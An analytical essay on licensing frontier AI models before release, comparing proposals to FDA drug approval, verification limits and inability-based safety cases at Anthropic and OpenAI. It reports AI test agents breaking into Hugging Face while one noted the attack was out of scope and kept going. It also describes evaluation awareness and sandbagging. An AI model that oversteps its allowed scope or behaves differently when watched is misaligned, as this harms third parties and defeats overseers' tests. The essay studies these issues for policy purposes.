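# Licensing AI models before release when nobody can certify that they are aligned

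## Why a rule requiring proof of safety could amount to a ban

Under approval regulation, nobody may sell or use a product until a regulator has accepted evidence about it. Most countries regulate new medicines this way, and in the United States the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves them. Since 2023, a number of scientists, officials and legislators have proposed the same kind of rule for frontier models, which are among the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told the US Senate that developers should have to demonstrate rigorously to regulators that their systems are safe before releasing them, and he cited nuclear power, aviation and medicines as precedents (*Written Statement of Stuart Russell*, 2023). In May 2026, Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, said that officials were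 studying an order under which new models would be released once "proven safe, just like an FDA drug" (Bloomberg Government, *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says*, 2026). The technology industry and other parts of the White House pushed back (CSIS, *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*), and the order that followed was much milder.

A rule requiring proof of safety is harder to meet for AI models than for medicines. Drug companies know roughly how to show safety through clinical trials, but developers have no accepted method for showing that a frontier model is aligned. Whether such a rule would work as a licence or as a ban depends on what happens while no accepted method exists.

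### The argument and its terms

In numbered form the argument runs:

1. The rule forbids a developer to release a frontier model without proof that the model is aligned.
2. At present nobody can supply that proof for a highly capable model.
3. So the rule blocks every highly capable model, for as long as nobody can.
4. The government then keeps the block, lowers the standard, or accepts evidence of some other kind.

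A model is aligned if it pursues what its developers and users intend, even when nobody is observing it or it could gain by doing otherwise. Harm from misalignment is done by a model against the wishes of the people who run it, whereas in misuse a person does the harm, with the model as a tool. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and one of them wrote that the attack was outside the intended scope and that they should continue anyway. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, cites this as a case of misalignment. He also warns against inferring misalignment from results. An aligned system can cause harm by accident and a misaligned one may happen to cause none, so a regulator who wants to test for alignment has to specify beforehand what the model should be aligned with.

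Three more terms describe the rule itself. The burden of proof determines whether the developer must show that the model is safe or the government must show that it is dangerous. The standard of proof is how strong the evidence must be for the decision to favor the developer. The default outcome is what happens to the model when the evidence is missing or inconclusive.

Suppose two developers each want to release a frontier model. Alder has tested its model on 10,000 tasks where it could have gained by cheating, and saw no cheating. Birch has run no tests. Under the strict rule, the burden is on the developers, the standard is proof and the default is no release. Neither model could be released, because a clean test record doesn't prove anything about the next task. If the government instead had to prove a model dangerous before stopping it, both models could be released, because the government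 has no proof either. If the burden stayed on the developers but the standard were a clean record on tests of this kind, Alder could release its model and Birch could not. If only the default changed, so that an application the regulator found inconclusive was cleared automatically after 90 days, Alder could release its model without any official having found it safe, while Birch would have nothing to submit.

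The "evidence of some other kind" in line 4 could be an inability argument, that a model is safe because it lacks the capability to cause the harm in question. It could also be evidence about how the developer built the model. Process certification relies on this kind of evidence to approve a product that nobody can test well enough. A legislature could also write a state-of-the-art clause, which would require developers to use the best methods available at the time.

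### What "demonstrated safety" could mean

People who call for such a rule tend to use "prove", "demonstrate" and "show" interchangeably, but the words cover at least four standards. From strongest to weakest, these are a formal proof, a statistical bound on failures, a safety case, and a search that found no harm.

A formal proof is a mathematical demonstration that a system meets its specification on every possible input. *No Certificate for Alignment* (Agarwal, 2026) illustrates this with a sorting algorithm. Programmers accept the algorithm because they can prove that it puts every admissible list in order, not because of how many lists they have tested.

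People who think it is hopeless to try to prove an AI safe often cite Rice's theorem. According to *Rice's Theorem*, an explainer on the Alignment Forum, no general procedure can determine whether an arbitrary program has a given nontrivial property of what programs compute. A property is nontrivial if some programs have it and others lack it, which is surely true of alignment once it is defined precisely enough. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) gives an intuition for the proof. Imagine a checker that correctly sorts all programs into aligned and misaligned. A programmer could then write a program that contains the checker, runs it on its own code, and misbehaves if the verdict is "aligned" but behaves well if it is "misaligned". The checker is wrong about this program either way, so no checker can be right about all programs.

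The theorem rules out a test that works for all programs, but it is still possible to prove things about a particular one. A reply in the forum thread *Rice's Theorem says that AIs can't determine much* gives the example of a program that consists of "return 0", which plainly halts. Melo and colleagues argue that developers should build systems to be provable from the start. Their simplest design adds a judge function that inspects each of the model's outputs and replaces any it rejects with a harmless one that it accepts. Provided that the model always finishes its computation, this guarantees that the combined system's output satisfies the judge function. Two large difficulties remain. Somebody has to write a judge function that captures what people want. And an agent, which calls a model in a loop, may never reach a final state, so the design also needs a hard limit on the number of steps.

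Another reason not to rely on Rice's theorem is that, as Agarwal concedes, it does not strictly apply to language models in actual use, which have fixed context windows and finite numerical precision. In principle one could check such a model on every input, but a prompt of just 100 characters, at eight bits each, has 2^800 possible values, a number with 241 digits. For these systems Agarwal relies instead on results about how fast the computation needed for verification grows. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, extends the impossibility to the class of all finite hardware configurations. He treats the question of whether a certified property survives once a system may modify itself as a separate problem, which would matter to a regulator whose licence covers one fixed version.

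These results give line 2 of the argument less support than one might think. Agarwal's main result is a trilemma: no procedure can pass only aligned systems, pass all aligned systems, and run in reasonable time, though any two of these are possible together. A licensing authority can give up the second and reject some aligned models, as long as it never passes a misaligned one and some useful models get through. Großmann, who argues that alignment is not solvable in general, also grants that the worst-case results do not make every restricted system hard to verify. Line 2 rests on more ordinary obstacles to proof. Nobody has a formal specification of alignment that covers general use, and developers produce frontier models by adjusting billions of parameters in training, which leaves internal workings that, in Russell's account, are largely impossible to understand.

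Even a finished proof would cover only a mathematical description of the system. *Are you saying we need provably safe AI?*, a page accompanying the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the example of using a circuit diagram to prove that a program cannot change a certain memory cell. That proof is only as reliable as the theory of how transistors behave.

A statistical bound limits how often a system fails, but not with certainty. Agarwal's toy model illustrates why testing cannot do more. It takes a number between 0 and 1 and outputs 1 if the number is above a cut-off and 0 otherwise, and it counts as aligned if the cut-off is at most 0.05. A model with a cut-off of 0.04 is aligned and one with a cut-off of 0.06 is not, yet both give the same answers on nine tests at 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9. More tests narrow the gaps between test points but never close them. Random testing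 can still bound the failure rate at a chosen confidence level. If the failure rate is *p*, the chance of *n* clean tests in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which drops below 5% once *p* exceeds roughly 3/*n*. Alder's 10,000 clean tests therefore support a claim, at 95% confidence, that its model fails at most about 3 times in 10,000. Over a million such tasks a day, that rate would allow about 300 failures.

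The calculation also assumes that the test tasks resemble real use and that the model behaves the same way in both. Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that it is being tested, undermines the second assumption. Großmann cites an experiment by Deckenbach and colleagues, who trained models further on texts that describe evaluation procedures. The models then refused harmful requests more often on safety benchmarks, which suggests that knowing about evaluation procedures can make a model appear safer than it is.

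Some advocates still want a numerical standard. In Shapira's *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*, a podcast debate from November 2025, Tegmark, an MIT professor who wants superintelligence (AI that far exceeds people at everything) prohibited for now, debated Ball, a former White House adviser on AI. Tegmark wanted a standard like the one for nuclear reactors, whose builders, he said, must calculate that the risk of a meltdown is below one in 10,000 years. He also said that he and three graduate students had estimated that one popular scheme for controlling a superintelligence would fail 92% of the time, even in their most optimistic scenario. If that is anywhere near right, no superintelligence under that scheme would meet any limit a regulator might set, so a numerical standard would in effect ban it. Tegmark would presumably accept this, since he thinks nobody should build a superintelligence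 before somebody can control it.

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It may contain proofs and failure rates, and may also rest on expert judgement. *Affirmative safety* (2024) recommends that AI standards follow high-risk industries with mature risk management, where the developer has to show that risks stay below acceptable levels. Ball's objection in Shapira's debate applies most strongly to this requirement. Aviation authorities, he said, ask manufacturers for positive statements about subsystems, for instance that the chemistry of an engine's turbines conforms to a technical standard, and never for proof that a plane won't crash. He doubted that anyone could say what the corresponding statements would be for a system as general as a frontier model. Tegmark had said earlier in the debate that supplying the definitions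 and the numbers was the company's job. His rule was "reject. Come back when you can" for a company that cannot make a convincing case that its system won't overthrow the US government.

The weakest reading of "proof of safety" requires only that the developer or an outside team spend a given number of hours trying to make the model misbehave and fail. Developers can meet this standard today, but doing so shows only that a particular group of people, with particular tools and limited time, did not find a problem. The result is even weaker evidence of safety if the model can recognise when it is being tested.

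Russell proposed narrowing the claim while keeping the standard of proof high. He called "safe" too general and ill-defined a requirement, and suggested that regulators at minimum demand proof that a system will not do certain plainly unacceptable things, including copying itself, breaking into other computers and defaming real people. This makes the specification easier to write, but it may not make the rule easier to satisfy. A proof that a chatbot never defames anybody, whatever its users type, needs a formal definition of defamation and has to cover every input. Taken literally, the defamation requirement alone would probably keep all general-purpose chatbots off the market.

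### A burden of proof and a ban

People asked early on whether requiring proof of safety would be a ban under another name. In *Reframing the burden of proof*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, Akash (2023) argued that companies should have to prove their models safe, rather than auditors having to prove them dangerous. Akash reasoned that the possible harm from a model far exceeds the harm from delay, that tests may miss dangerous properties, and that developers have more money and better access to the models than any auditor.

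A commenter replied that anyone who wants AI development banned should say so. Akash answered that requiring developers to show safety beyond a reasonable doubt seemed quite different from a ban. The commenter was not persuaded, arguing that nobody knew what a proof of safety for a model would look like, so a literal reading of the requirement would stop all development. A looser reading might produce a proof thousands of pages long that only firms with compliance departments could afford to write, or a proof of some narrow point with little bearing on safety, such as that a model never prints a racial slur. The post had already acknowledged much of this in a footnote, which said there were no concrete answers yet about what evidence would suffice. Its stated default, until companies could develop the tests, was that "we should err on the side of caution".

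Both a burden of proof and a ban can let developers proceed once certain conditions are met, so that possibility alone can't justify Akash's distinction between them. The statement that Tegmark defended in Shapira's debate calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably, and strong public buy-in. When Tegmark explained how a law might do this, Ball remarked that Tegmark was now describing a licensing regime. The rules differ in who decides whether a developer can proceed. Under a burden of proof, a single developer with good enough evidence applies to a regulator and gets an answer. Under the statement's terms, the developer would also have to wait for strong public buy-in, and under a flat prohibition, it would have to wait until the legislature changed the law.

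A rule that allows a model once it is proven safe differs from an outright ban, but the difference doesn't help developers this year because nobody can yet provide the proof. For now the rule works as a ban, and the proof it requires is a target for research. How good a target it is depends on what the rule forbids in the meantime. Ball argued that researchers cannot find out whether a superintelligence is safe by speculation and have to build at least large parts of it and study them under constraint. If he is right, a rule against *building* such models prevents the work that would produce the evidence, while a rule against *releasing* them lets that work continue.

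A developer that cannot get a licence to release a model could still use it internally. METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models, points out in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) that internal use can carry unacceptable risks of misuse or misalignment, and that someone could steal the stored model. METR wants oversight to begin well before release.

The rule would also exempt most AI, because it would apply only to models above some threshold. Legislators might set that threshold by the computing power used in training or by what a model can do. Tegmark wants ordinary liability law to keep governing tools such as self-driving cars and AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes. Ball doubts that a statute can set the threshold in the right place. He expects that by about 2030 there will be a system that has largely solved mathematics and reasons better than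 any lawyer without posing the dangers Tegmark has in mind, and he fears that a legal definition of superintelligence would cover it.

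## Drug approval in the United States: what "proof of safety" means in practice

Congress passed the drug law that AI proposals copy in two steps, each after a disaster. In 1937 the S.E. Massengill Company sold a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a drug against streptococcal infections. Its laboratory had tested the liquid for flavour, appearance and fragrance, but not for toxicity. *Certified Safe* (2024), a detailed proposal for licensing frontier AI, recounts that the liquid contained diethylene glycol, a poison used as antifreeze, and killed more than 100 people.

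The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938 then required companies to give the FDA evidence of a new drug's safety before selling it, including "adequate tests by all methods reasonably applicable". Congress thus tied the duty to existing methods, and toxicity tests were already available. An American Medical Association laboratory had found the poison in Massengill's product as soon as it looked for one. But the default favoured the company, because a drug could go on sale if the FDA did not object within 60 days.

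That default nearly let thalidomide onto the American market. In September 1960 the company Richardson-Merrell applied to sell it as a sedative. Frances Kelsey, the FDA medical officer reviewing the application, judged the safety evidence inadequate and sent it back, which restarted the 60 days. She did the same each time the company resubmitted. She could not have shown at that point that thalidomide was dangerous, but she only had to find that the company had not shown it to be safe. Doctors in West Germany and Australia then linked the drug to severe birth defects, which affected roughly 10,000 children worldwide. *Certified Safe* puts the number in the United States at 17.

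The 1962 amendments ended automatic clearance, so a new drug now needs the FDA's explicit approval. They also required companies to show by "substantial evidence" that a drug works. The statute defines such evidence as adequate and well-controlled investigations from which qualified experts could "fairly and responsibly" conclude that the drug has the effect its maker claims. Congress asked for good studies and a professional judgement about them, which is far less than mathematical proof.

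### What the trials measure

A company first tests a new drug on animals and then asks the FDA for permission to test it on people. Phase I trials look for basic toxicity, usually in 20 to 100 healthy volunteers. Phase II trials give the drug to as many as several hundred patients with the disease, and phase III trials give it to several hundred or a few thousand. The trials can take a decade, and the FDA's review of the results takes another 6 to 10 months. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, point out that the regulator sees the trials at roughly the same time as the company, and that the system's main cost is these experiments, not the agency's decision.

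For decades the FDA usually interpreted the plural "investigations" as requiring at least two positive trials, which makes it less likely that an ineffective drug passes by chance. If a drug does nothing and each trial has a 2.5% chance of wrongly showing a benefit, the chance that two independent trials both do so is 0.025 × 0.025 = 0.000625, or 1 in 1,600.

This is the chance that a useless drug passes, which differs from the chance that an approved drug is useless. The second figure also depends on the mix of useful and useless drugs that companies submit. If they submit 1,600 useless drugs and 100 useful ones, and each trial detects a useful drug 80% of the time, then requiring one trial would let through 40 useless drugs and 80 useful ones, so a third of the approved drugs would be useless. Requiring two trials would let through only 1 useless drug and 64 useful ones, but the regulator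 would reject 36 useful drugs instead of 20.

Companies could meet this standard because randomised trials already gave them a way to measure a drug's effects. In 1948, British researchers published a trial that randomly assigned 107 tuberculosis patients to streptomycin and bed rest or to bed rest alone. After six months, 4 of the 55 patients on streptomycin had died, compared with 14 of the other 52. The researchers could attribute the difference to streptomycin without understanding how it worked, because random assignment had made the groups alike in other respects. This method relies on the drug acting the same way in a trial as in ordinary use. That is a safe assumption for a drug, but not for an AI model with evaluation awareness, which can sometimes detect that it is being tested and may then behave differently.

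These numbers all concern effectiveness. The FDA sets no such threshold for safety and instead judges whether a drug's benefits outweigh its risks for the use stated on the label. In *United States v. Rutherford* (1979), the Supreme Court observed that few if any drugs are completely safe and that the agency calls a drug safe when the expected benefit justifies the risk. The trials could not prove a drug harmless. By the 3/*n* rule that applied to Alder's tests, if none of 3,000 patients has a particular side effect, its true rate is probably below 1 in 1,000. If a million people later take the drug, as many as 1,000 of them might still suffer it.

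In 1998 the FDA approved even thalidomide, for a painful complication of leprosy. The drug was as dangerous to a fetus as it had been in 1960, but the FDA was now considering a different use, with a benefit to weigh against the harm and strict controls to keep the drug away from pregnant women.

### Where the evidence was slow or missing

The effectiveness requirement also applied to drugs that the FDA had cleared since 1938 on evidence of safety alone. Many of them had no adequate trials, so applying the new standard literally would have taken many drugs off the market. Congress gave manufacturers two years to gather evidence. In 1966 the FDA engaged the National Academy of Sciences to assemble expert panels to review the products. Most of the products stayed on sale during the review, although a new drug could not be sold without evidence of effectiveness. In 1972 a federal court ordered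 the agency to speed up the work. By 1984, 22 years after the law introduced the requirement, the FDA had found 2,225 of the 3,443 products under review effective and 1,051, almost a third, not effective, with 167 still pending.

AIDS also put pressure on the rule for new drugs. Trials that measured survival took longer than patients could wait, and in 1988 more than 1,000 patients and activists protested outside the FDA's headquarters. In 1992 the agency adopted accelerated approval. For a serious disease, a company may rely on a surrogate endpoint, which is a measurement, such as a rise in the immune cells that HIV destroys, that is reasonably likely to predict a benefit to patients. The company must then confirm the benefit in further trials, or the FDA can withdraw the approval.

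The requirement to complete confirmatory trials after accelerated approval has been hard to enforce. In 2022 the inspector general of the US health department found that confirmatory trials were incomplete for 104 of the 278 accelerated approvals granted through the end of 2021. In 35 of those 104 cases, at least one trial had passed its planned completion date. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of the drugs that the FDA approved in 2008 by any route, which found that five years later companies had fulfilled 26 of 85 commitments to study their drugs after approval. Once a drug is on sale, its maker has much less reason to finish these studies quickly. Congress responded in December 2022 by letting the FDA require that a confirmatory trial be under way before it grants accelerated approval.

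Biogen ran two large trials of aducanumab, a drug for Alzheimer's disease, and stopped both in March 2019, when an interim analysis predicted failure. With more data, Biogen found that patients on the high dose in one trial had declined 22% more slowly than those on placebo. The other trial showed no benefit. In November 2020 the FDA asked its outside advisers whether the positive trial could serve as primary evidence that the drug worked. Ten voted no, one was uncertain and none voted yes.

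The arithmetic supports the advisers. The chance that a useless drug passes two trials out of two is 1 in 1,600, but the chance that it passes at least one of two is 1 − 0.975², about 1 in 20. The FDA still approved aducanumab in June 2021, through the accelerated procedure, because the drug cleared amyloid plaques from the brain. The agency had not asked the advisers to vote on this surrogate endpoint, and three of them resigned. It gave Biogen until 2030 to confirm a benefit. In 2022 Medicare, which insures most older Americans, decided to pay for the drug only in clinical trials. In January 2024 Biogen announced that it would stop selling the drug and end the confirmatory trial, citing other priorities rather than any problem with safety or effectiveness. The question the advisers had voted on was therefore never answered.

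Even a regulator with a good way to measure what it regulates has lowered its standard under pressure, by accepting a surrogate measurement that was easier to obtain. This was probably right for AIDS drugs, because the surrogate was reasonably connected to survival and the patients were dying. With aducanumab, the FDA turned to a surrogate after the direct evidence was mixed.

### Carrying the model over to AI

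Carpenter and Ezell ask which conditions made approval regulation work for medicines and whether frontier AI meets them. Their first doubt is whether an AI model is a stable enough product to license. A licensed drug is the same molecule in every pill, so reports from thousands of patients are all evidence about the same product. A model changes when somebody trains it further or connects it to software that lets it act on its own. If every such change counts as a new product, the regulator will receive more applications than it can review, but if none does, a licence will cover systems that nobody has tested.

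Carpenter and Ezell also describe deeper uncertainty than drug regulators face. Most of the harms a drug can cause are of known types. Toxicologists know to look for liver damage, for instance, and how to estimate its probability. With a frontier model, a regulator may be able to list the possible harms but not estimate their probabilities, or may be unable to list them at all. Carpenter and Ezell compare red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour, to the stress tests that banks went through before 2008, which did not include a fall in house prices as severe as the one that followed.

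A third difficulty is that the risk can spread. A drug that fails its trials harms nobody if it stays unused, but someone can steal and copy a trained model, which can then harm people who never used it. For this reason, Carpenter and Ezell raise the possibility of requiring approval before large training runs, and they think common rules across countries matter more for AI than for medicines. They do not present these difficulties as proof that approval regulation is impossible. Drug regulation took most of a century to develop, alongside pharmacology and statistics, and they think AI regulation might develop similarly.

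*Certified Safe* is an attempt to design such a regime now. It takes most of its procedure from aircraft certification and some from drug approval. The regime would apply to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, a threshold no model had reached when the paper appeared. A developer would first apply for authorisation to train, submitting a description of the model, forecasts of its capabilities at several points in training, and plans for safety and security. During training, the regulator would write a "certification basis", a list of requirements the finished model must meet, and the developer would plan an experiment for each. If the experiments succeeded, the regulator would permit release under stated conditions and continue to monitor the model.

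The procedure is worked out in detail, but the list of requirements is missing. *Certified Safe* says that each requirement should be specific and have a reliable test, and that together they should cover every important risk. It cites an aviation rule that a two-engine aircraft must be able to climb at a gradient of at least 1.2% at a certain point after take-off. Its example for AI is a low enough rate of harmful answers on a test of social bias. Nobody knows how to write a similarly specific and testable requirement for alignment. *Certified Safe* rates both writing the list and showing that a model meets it as "deep" challenges, meaning that approval regulation cannot succeed without much more work on them.

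A regulator in this position would be tempted to fill the list with whatever developers can already test. The AI Now Institute, a research organisation that studies the power of the technology industry, sees the appeal of requiring companies to vet their systems before release, but warns that this could become "check-box certification", which would distract from existing enforcement and make it easier for the industry to capture the regulator. Surrogate endpoints carry a similar danger, but researchers can later check a drug's surrogate against deaths and illness, whereas alignment so far has no accepted final measurement to check against.

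### Hinton's proposal and the cost of delay

In October 2026 Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, said on a podcast that AI companies, like drug companies, should have to convince a federal regulator that their products are safe before releasing them. He said this takes "about $1 billion worth of work" for a drug. Entrepreneur's *He Helped Create Modern AI* quotes him as saying that such a requirement "seems like the very least we should have for AI". Frontier developers could afford to spend $1 billion, but they have no agreed list of alignment experiments to spend it on.

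By November Hinton was describing something closer to what the FDA does. According to Libnanews' *IA : Hinton réclame des contrôles avant diffusion*, he wanted companies to submit evidence of a model's expected benefits and possible harms to an international authority before selling it. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has called for testing before release since 2023, also takes the FDA's analysis of costs and benefits as his model in *Demis Hassabis endorses preflight safety testing for AI*. Unlike a requirement that models be "proven safe", weighing benefits against risks would let a regulator license a useful model without proof that it is aligned, much as the FDA approves toxic cancer drugs. The regulator would still need some estimate of the risk, which is the hard part because of the uncertainty that Carpenter and Ezell describe.

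Critics reply that delaying approval also harms people. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, an essay written after Hassett's remarks in May 2026, gives the example of propranolol, a heart drug. The FDA first approved it in 1968, three years after it became available in Europe, and did not approve it for high blood pressure until well into the 1970s. The essay reports estimates that this and related delays caused thousands of deaths a year. It argues that officials are cautious because the public blames them for a drug that injures patients, but seldom for deaths that an unavailable drug would have prevented. It adds that models are often released and replaced within 10 to 15 months, while a drug takes 10 to 15 years to develop. Castro, in *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety*, also from May 2026, expects that officials would use the power of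 approval for political ends, and that foreign developers would release comparable models anyway.

Some of these drawbacks depend on how the rule is designed. *Certified Safe* has the regulator and the developer agree on requirements during training, which takes several months anyway, so that less work remains afterwards. The history of drug law also offers some evidence against the objection about foreign competition. European countries long had looser rules for medicines than the United States, and Carpenter and Ezell note that they eventually moved towards the American standard. But a drug company needs approval in each country where it sells, whereas people anywhere can download an AI model whose developer has published its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Castro's objection is therefore stronger for AI than for drugs.

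The essay cites the AIDS crisis to show the harm of delaying drug approval, but the crisis also showed that hurrying can do harm. In 1994 the Treatment Action Group, which had grown out of the protest movement, urged the FDA not to grant accelerated approval to the HIV drug saquinavir before a large trial. Patients already had several drugs that companies had tested only briefly, and their doctors could not tell how best to use them. Other activists wanted saquinavir at once.

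The main reply to the delay objection is that some harms leave no chance to correct the mistake. When the FDA takes a bad drug off the market, the harm mostly stops. Carpenter and Ezell warn that the most severe AI risks, if they occur, may create conditions that are hard to escape, which limits how far a government can rely on learning from experience. Akash's argument for putting the burden on developers rests on the same difference between harms that can be corrected and harms that can't.

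Suppose that releasing a model now brings benefits worth *B* a year and carries a probability *p* of an irreversible loss *L*. Waiting *T* years gives up benefits of about *BT*, so, leaving aside the value of postponing the loss, it is worthwhile only if it lowers *p* by more than *BT*/*L*. If the loss equals a thousand years of benefits, a two-year wait has to lower the probability by 0.2 percentage points. That is a small reduction, and people who think the loss could be human extinction would put *L* far higher. But something has to happen during the wait that lowers *p*. With a medicine, the regulator learns from the trial which drugs to keep off the market. If a frontier model has to wait and nobody learns anything about it in the meantime, the public gives up the benefits and gets little except postponement of the risk. The exception would be if the demand for proof itself led researchers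 to find the missing method, as some pollution laws led manufacturers to develop new technology.

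## Capability thresholds at Anthropic and OpenAI: when "the model is unable" stops being true

Until 2025, frontier developers could call their models safe without showing that they were aligned. They relied mostly on inability arguments, which hold that a model is too weak to cause serious harm. Such an argument covers both misuse and misalignment, because a model that can't design a bioweapon can't do it for a terrorist or on its own. A licensing authority could accept the argument on the basis of existing tests. But in 2025 and 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI found, for one danger after another, that they could no longer argue that their models were too weak.

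### How the argument works

Researchers worked out the argument in 2024, when they began adapting safety cases from older industries to AI. In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) distinguished four kinds of argument. A developer can argue that a model is unable to cause a catastrophe (inability), that restrictions around the model prevent one (control), that the model could cause one but reliably behaves as intended (trustworthiness), or that credible AI advisers vouch for it (deference). They expected developers to move through the four in roughly that order as models improved.

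An inability argument has four steps:

1. Name an unacceptable outcome and work out how a person, or the model itself, could bring it about.
2. Choose proxy tasks. These are harmless tasks that a model would be able to do if it could carry out one of those plans.
3. Test the model with strong elicitation, which means trying hard to get its best performance through good prompts, software tools and further training on the tasks.
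4. If the model still falls short by a comfortable margin, conclude that it cannot cause the outcome.

Without the third step, a low score might only reflect poor prompts or sandbagging, where the model deliberately does worse than it can.

Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, applied the method to cyberattacks. In their example, somebody without technical expertise attacks critical national infrastructure with the help of a model that might raise them to the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice". They start with the least sophisticated dangerous scenario because a model that fails there is unlikely to manage a harder one. The attacker has to find a weakness in a system and exploit it. The developer tests the model's ability to do each with capture-the-flag exercises, in which the solver has to find a string of characters hidden in a practice system.

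The template leaves the scores blank, so suppose that non-experts with only a search engine solve 5% of the exercises and apprentices solve 40%. Alder, the developer from the earlier example, gives its model tools and extra training, and non-experts who use it solve 12%. Alder has set its limit at 25%, below the apprentices' 40%, in case attackers find better ways of using the model than its own testers did. Because 12% is under the limit, Alder concludes that the model does not turn a non-expert into an apprentice for this kind of attack. It then repeats the comparison for other attackers and targets. Alder cannot test for entirely new kinds of attack, so for these Goemans and colleagues propose monitoring after release and a plan for taking the model offline.

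Suppose non-experts using Alder's next model solve 45% of the exercises. Alder can no longer argue that the model is unable to do the harm, but nobody has shown that the model is dangerous. A model that could do the harm would solve the exercises, so failing them is evidence of safety. Solving them is much weaker evidence of danger, because a real network may be larger than a practice system and may have people defending it. When the burden of proof is on the developer, this uncertainty counts against the application.

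Clymer and colleagues rated the argument strong on the confidence it could give but weak on "scalability", meaning how capable a model can become before the argument stops applying. A model that could automate half of all cognitive work by economic value would probably also have some of the dangerous capabilities, such as earning money online and copying itself. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) also expected models to cross the thresholds eventually. Developers would then need arguments that lack well-established methods, and the stakes would be higher.

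### From "sufficiently far below" to "could not rule out"

Anthropic reached this point over the risk that its models could help people make biological weapons. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework first published in 2023, tied capability thresholds to sets of safeguards called AI Safety Levels (ASLs). One threshold was the ability to significantly help people with a basic scientific education make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In February 2025 Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet under the ordinary safeguards, ASL-2, because it judged the model "sufficiently far below" that threshold.

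Three months later, Anthropic could not say the same of Claude Opus 4. The new model did clearly better on some of the proxy tasks, and some outside testers reported that it performed qualitatively differently from any model they had tested before. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that Anthropic had not determined whether Opus 4 needed the stricter ASL-3 safeguards but could not rule it out, so the company released the model with them.

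Anthropic's announcement of the decision explained that the policy already required the stricter safeguards if a model reached a threshold or if the company had "not yet determined" that the model was sufficiently far below it. Missing evidence therefore led to more safeguards but did not block release. Anthropic continued to use inability arguments elsewhere, concluding that Opus 4 did not need the next level, ASL-4, and that the less capable Claude Sonnet 4 did not approach the ASL-3 threshold.

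OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two main capability thresholds, "High" and "Critical". OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches High until it has sufficiently minimised the associated risks. If a model reaches Critical, the same requirement applies during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. In July 2025 OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as High in biology, without definitive evidence that it could help a novice cause severe harm. In February 2026 it treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity, again as a precaution.

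In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical capability in cybersecurity for GPT-6 Astra, much as Anthropic had been unable to prove that Opus 4 was below its own threshold. A model reaches the Critical level if, for example, it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems and build working attacks on them without human help. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that this preliminary finding led OpenAI to pause some of its work on the model. Further testing then showed that the claim of inability was false for Astra, whereas for Opus 4 it had only become unprovable. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) stated that the company now believed Astra met the threshold, the first of its models to do so. According to InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical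 for Cybersecurity* (2026), the model had found previously unknown vulnerabilities in a browser and an operating system kernel, and had built working exploits for them.

Anthropic still makes an inability argument about the most severe biological risks. Its current policy has one threshold for help with known kinds of chemical and biological weapons (CB-1) and another for help with novel ones (CB-2). In the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the document on testing and safeguards released with the model in September 2026, Anthropic judged that the model had reached CB-1 but not CB-2.

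That conclusion depends on how Anthropic defines CB-2, and the definition changed in 2026. Under the February wording of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a model reached CB-2 if it could "significantly help" threat actors, such as moderately resourced teams with expert backing, to produce weapons far more destructive than COVID-19. Under the wording of 26 May, a model reaches it if it can substitute for scarce experts, so that a well-resourced team could do without one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. Two weeks after the change, Anthropic wrote that its model Mythos 5, without safeguards, could give significant help to well-resourced threat actors, but judged that it had not reached CB-2. That judgement would have been harder to defend under the February wording, although the new wording is broader in that it also covers weapons about as destructive as COVID-19.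 Anthropic says the revision tracks the threat more accurately. That may be right, but a licensing authority would want to fix the definition before it sees an applicant's results.

The inability argument can also fail when a test doesn't include hard enough tasks. The argument needs an upper limit on what a model can do, but a test that is too easy for the model gives only a lower limit. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in working time for a skilled person, that the model completes half the time. In May 2026 it cautioned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, and the best models had by then reached that range. If an attack would take an expert 240 hours, a model with a measured horizon of 4 hours falls short by a factor of 60. But if the measurement shows only "at least 16 hours", the true horizon might be 20 hours or 300,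 and the developer cannot state any margin.

### What a licensing authority could still accept

If a law had required a licence since the start of 2025 and had accepted inability arguments, Anthropic would have lost that route for its leading model in May and OpenAI in July. A general-purpose model has to be safe from every serious danger, so one failed argument, in this case about biology, is enough to block a licence. Two companies are a small sample, and both were acting as a precaution. But frontier developers use similar methods and their models are seldom far apart in capability, so approvals for leading models could well stop within a few months of each other, without any model having done harm. Less capable models, such as Sonnet 4, could still pass.

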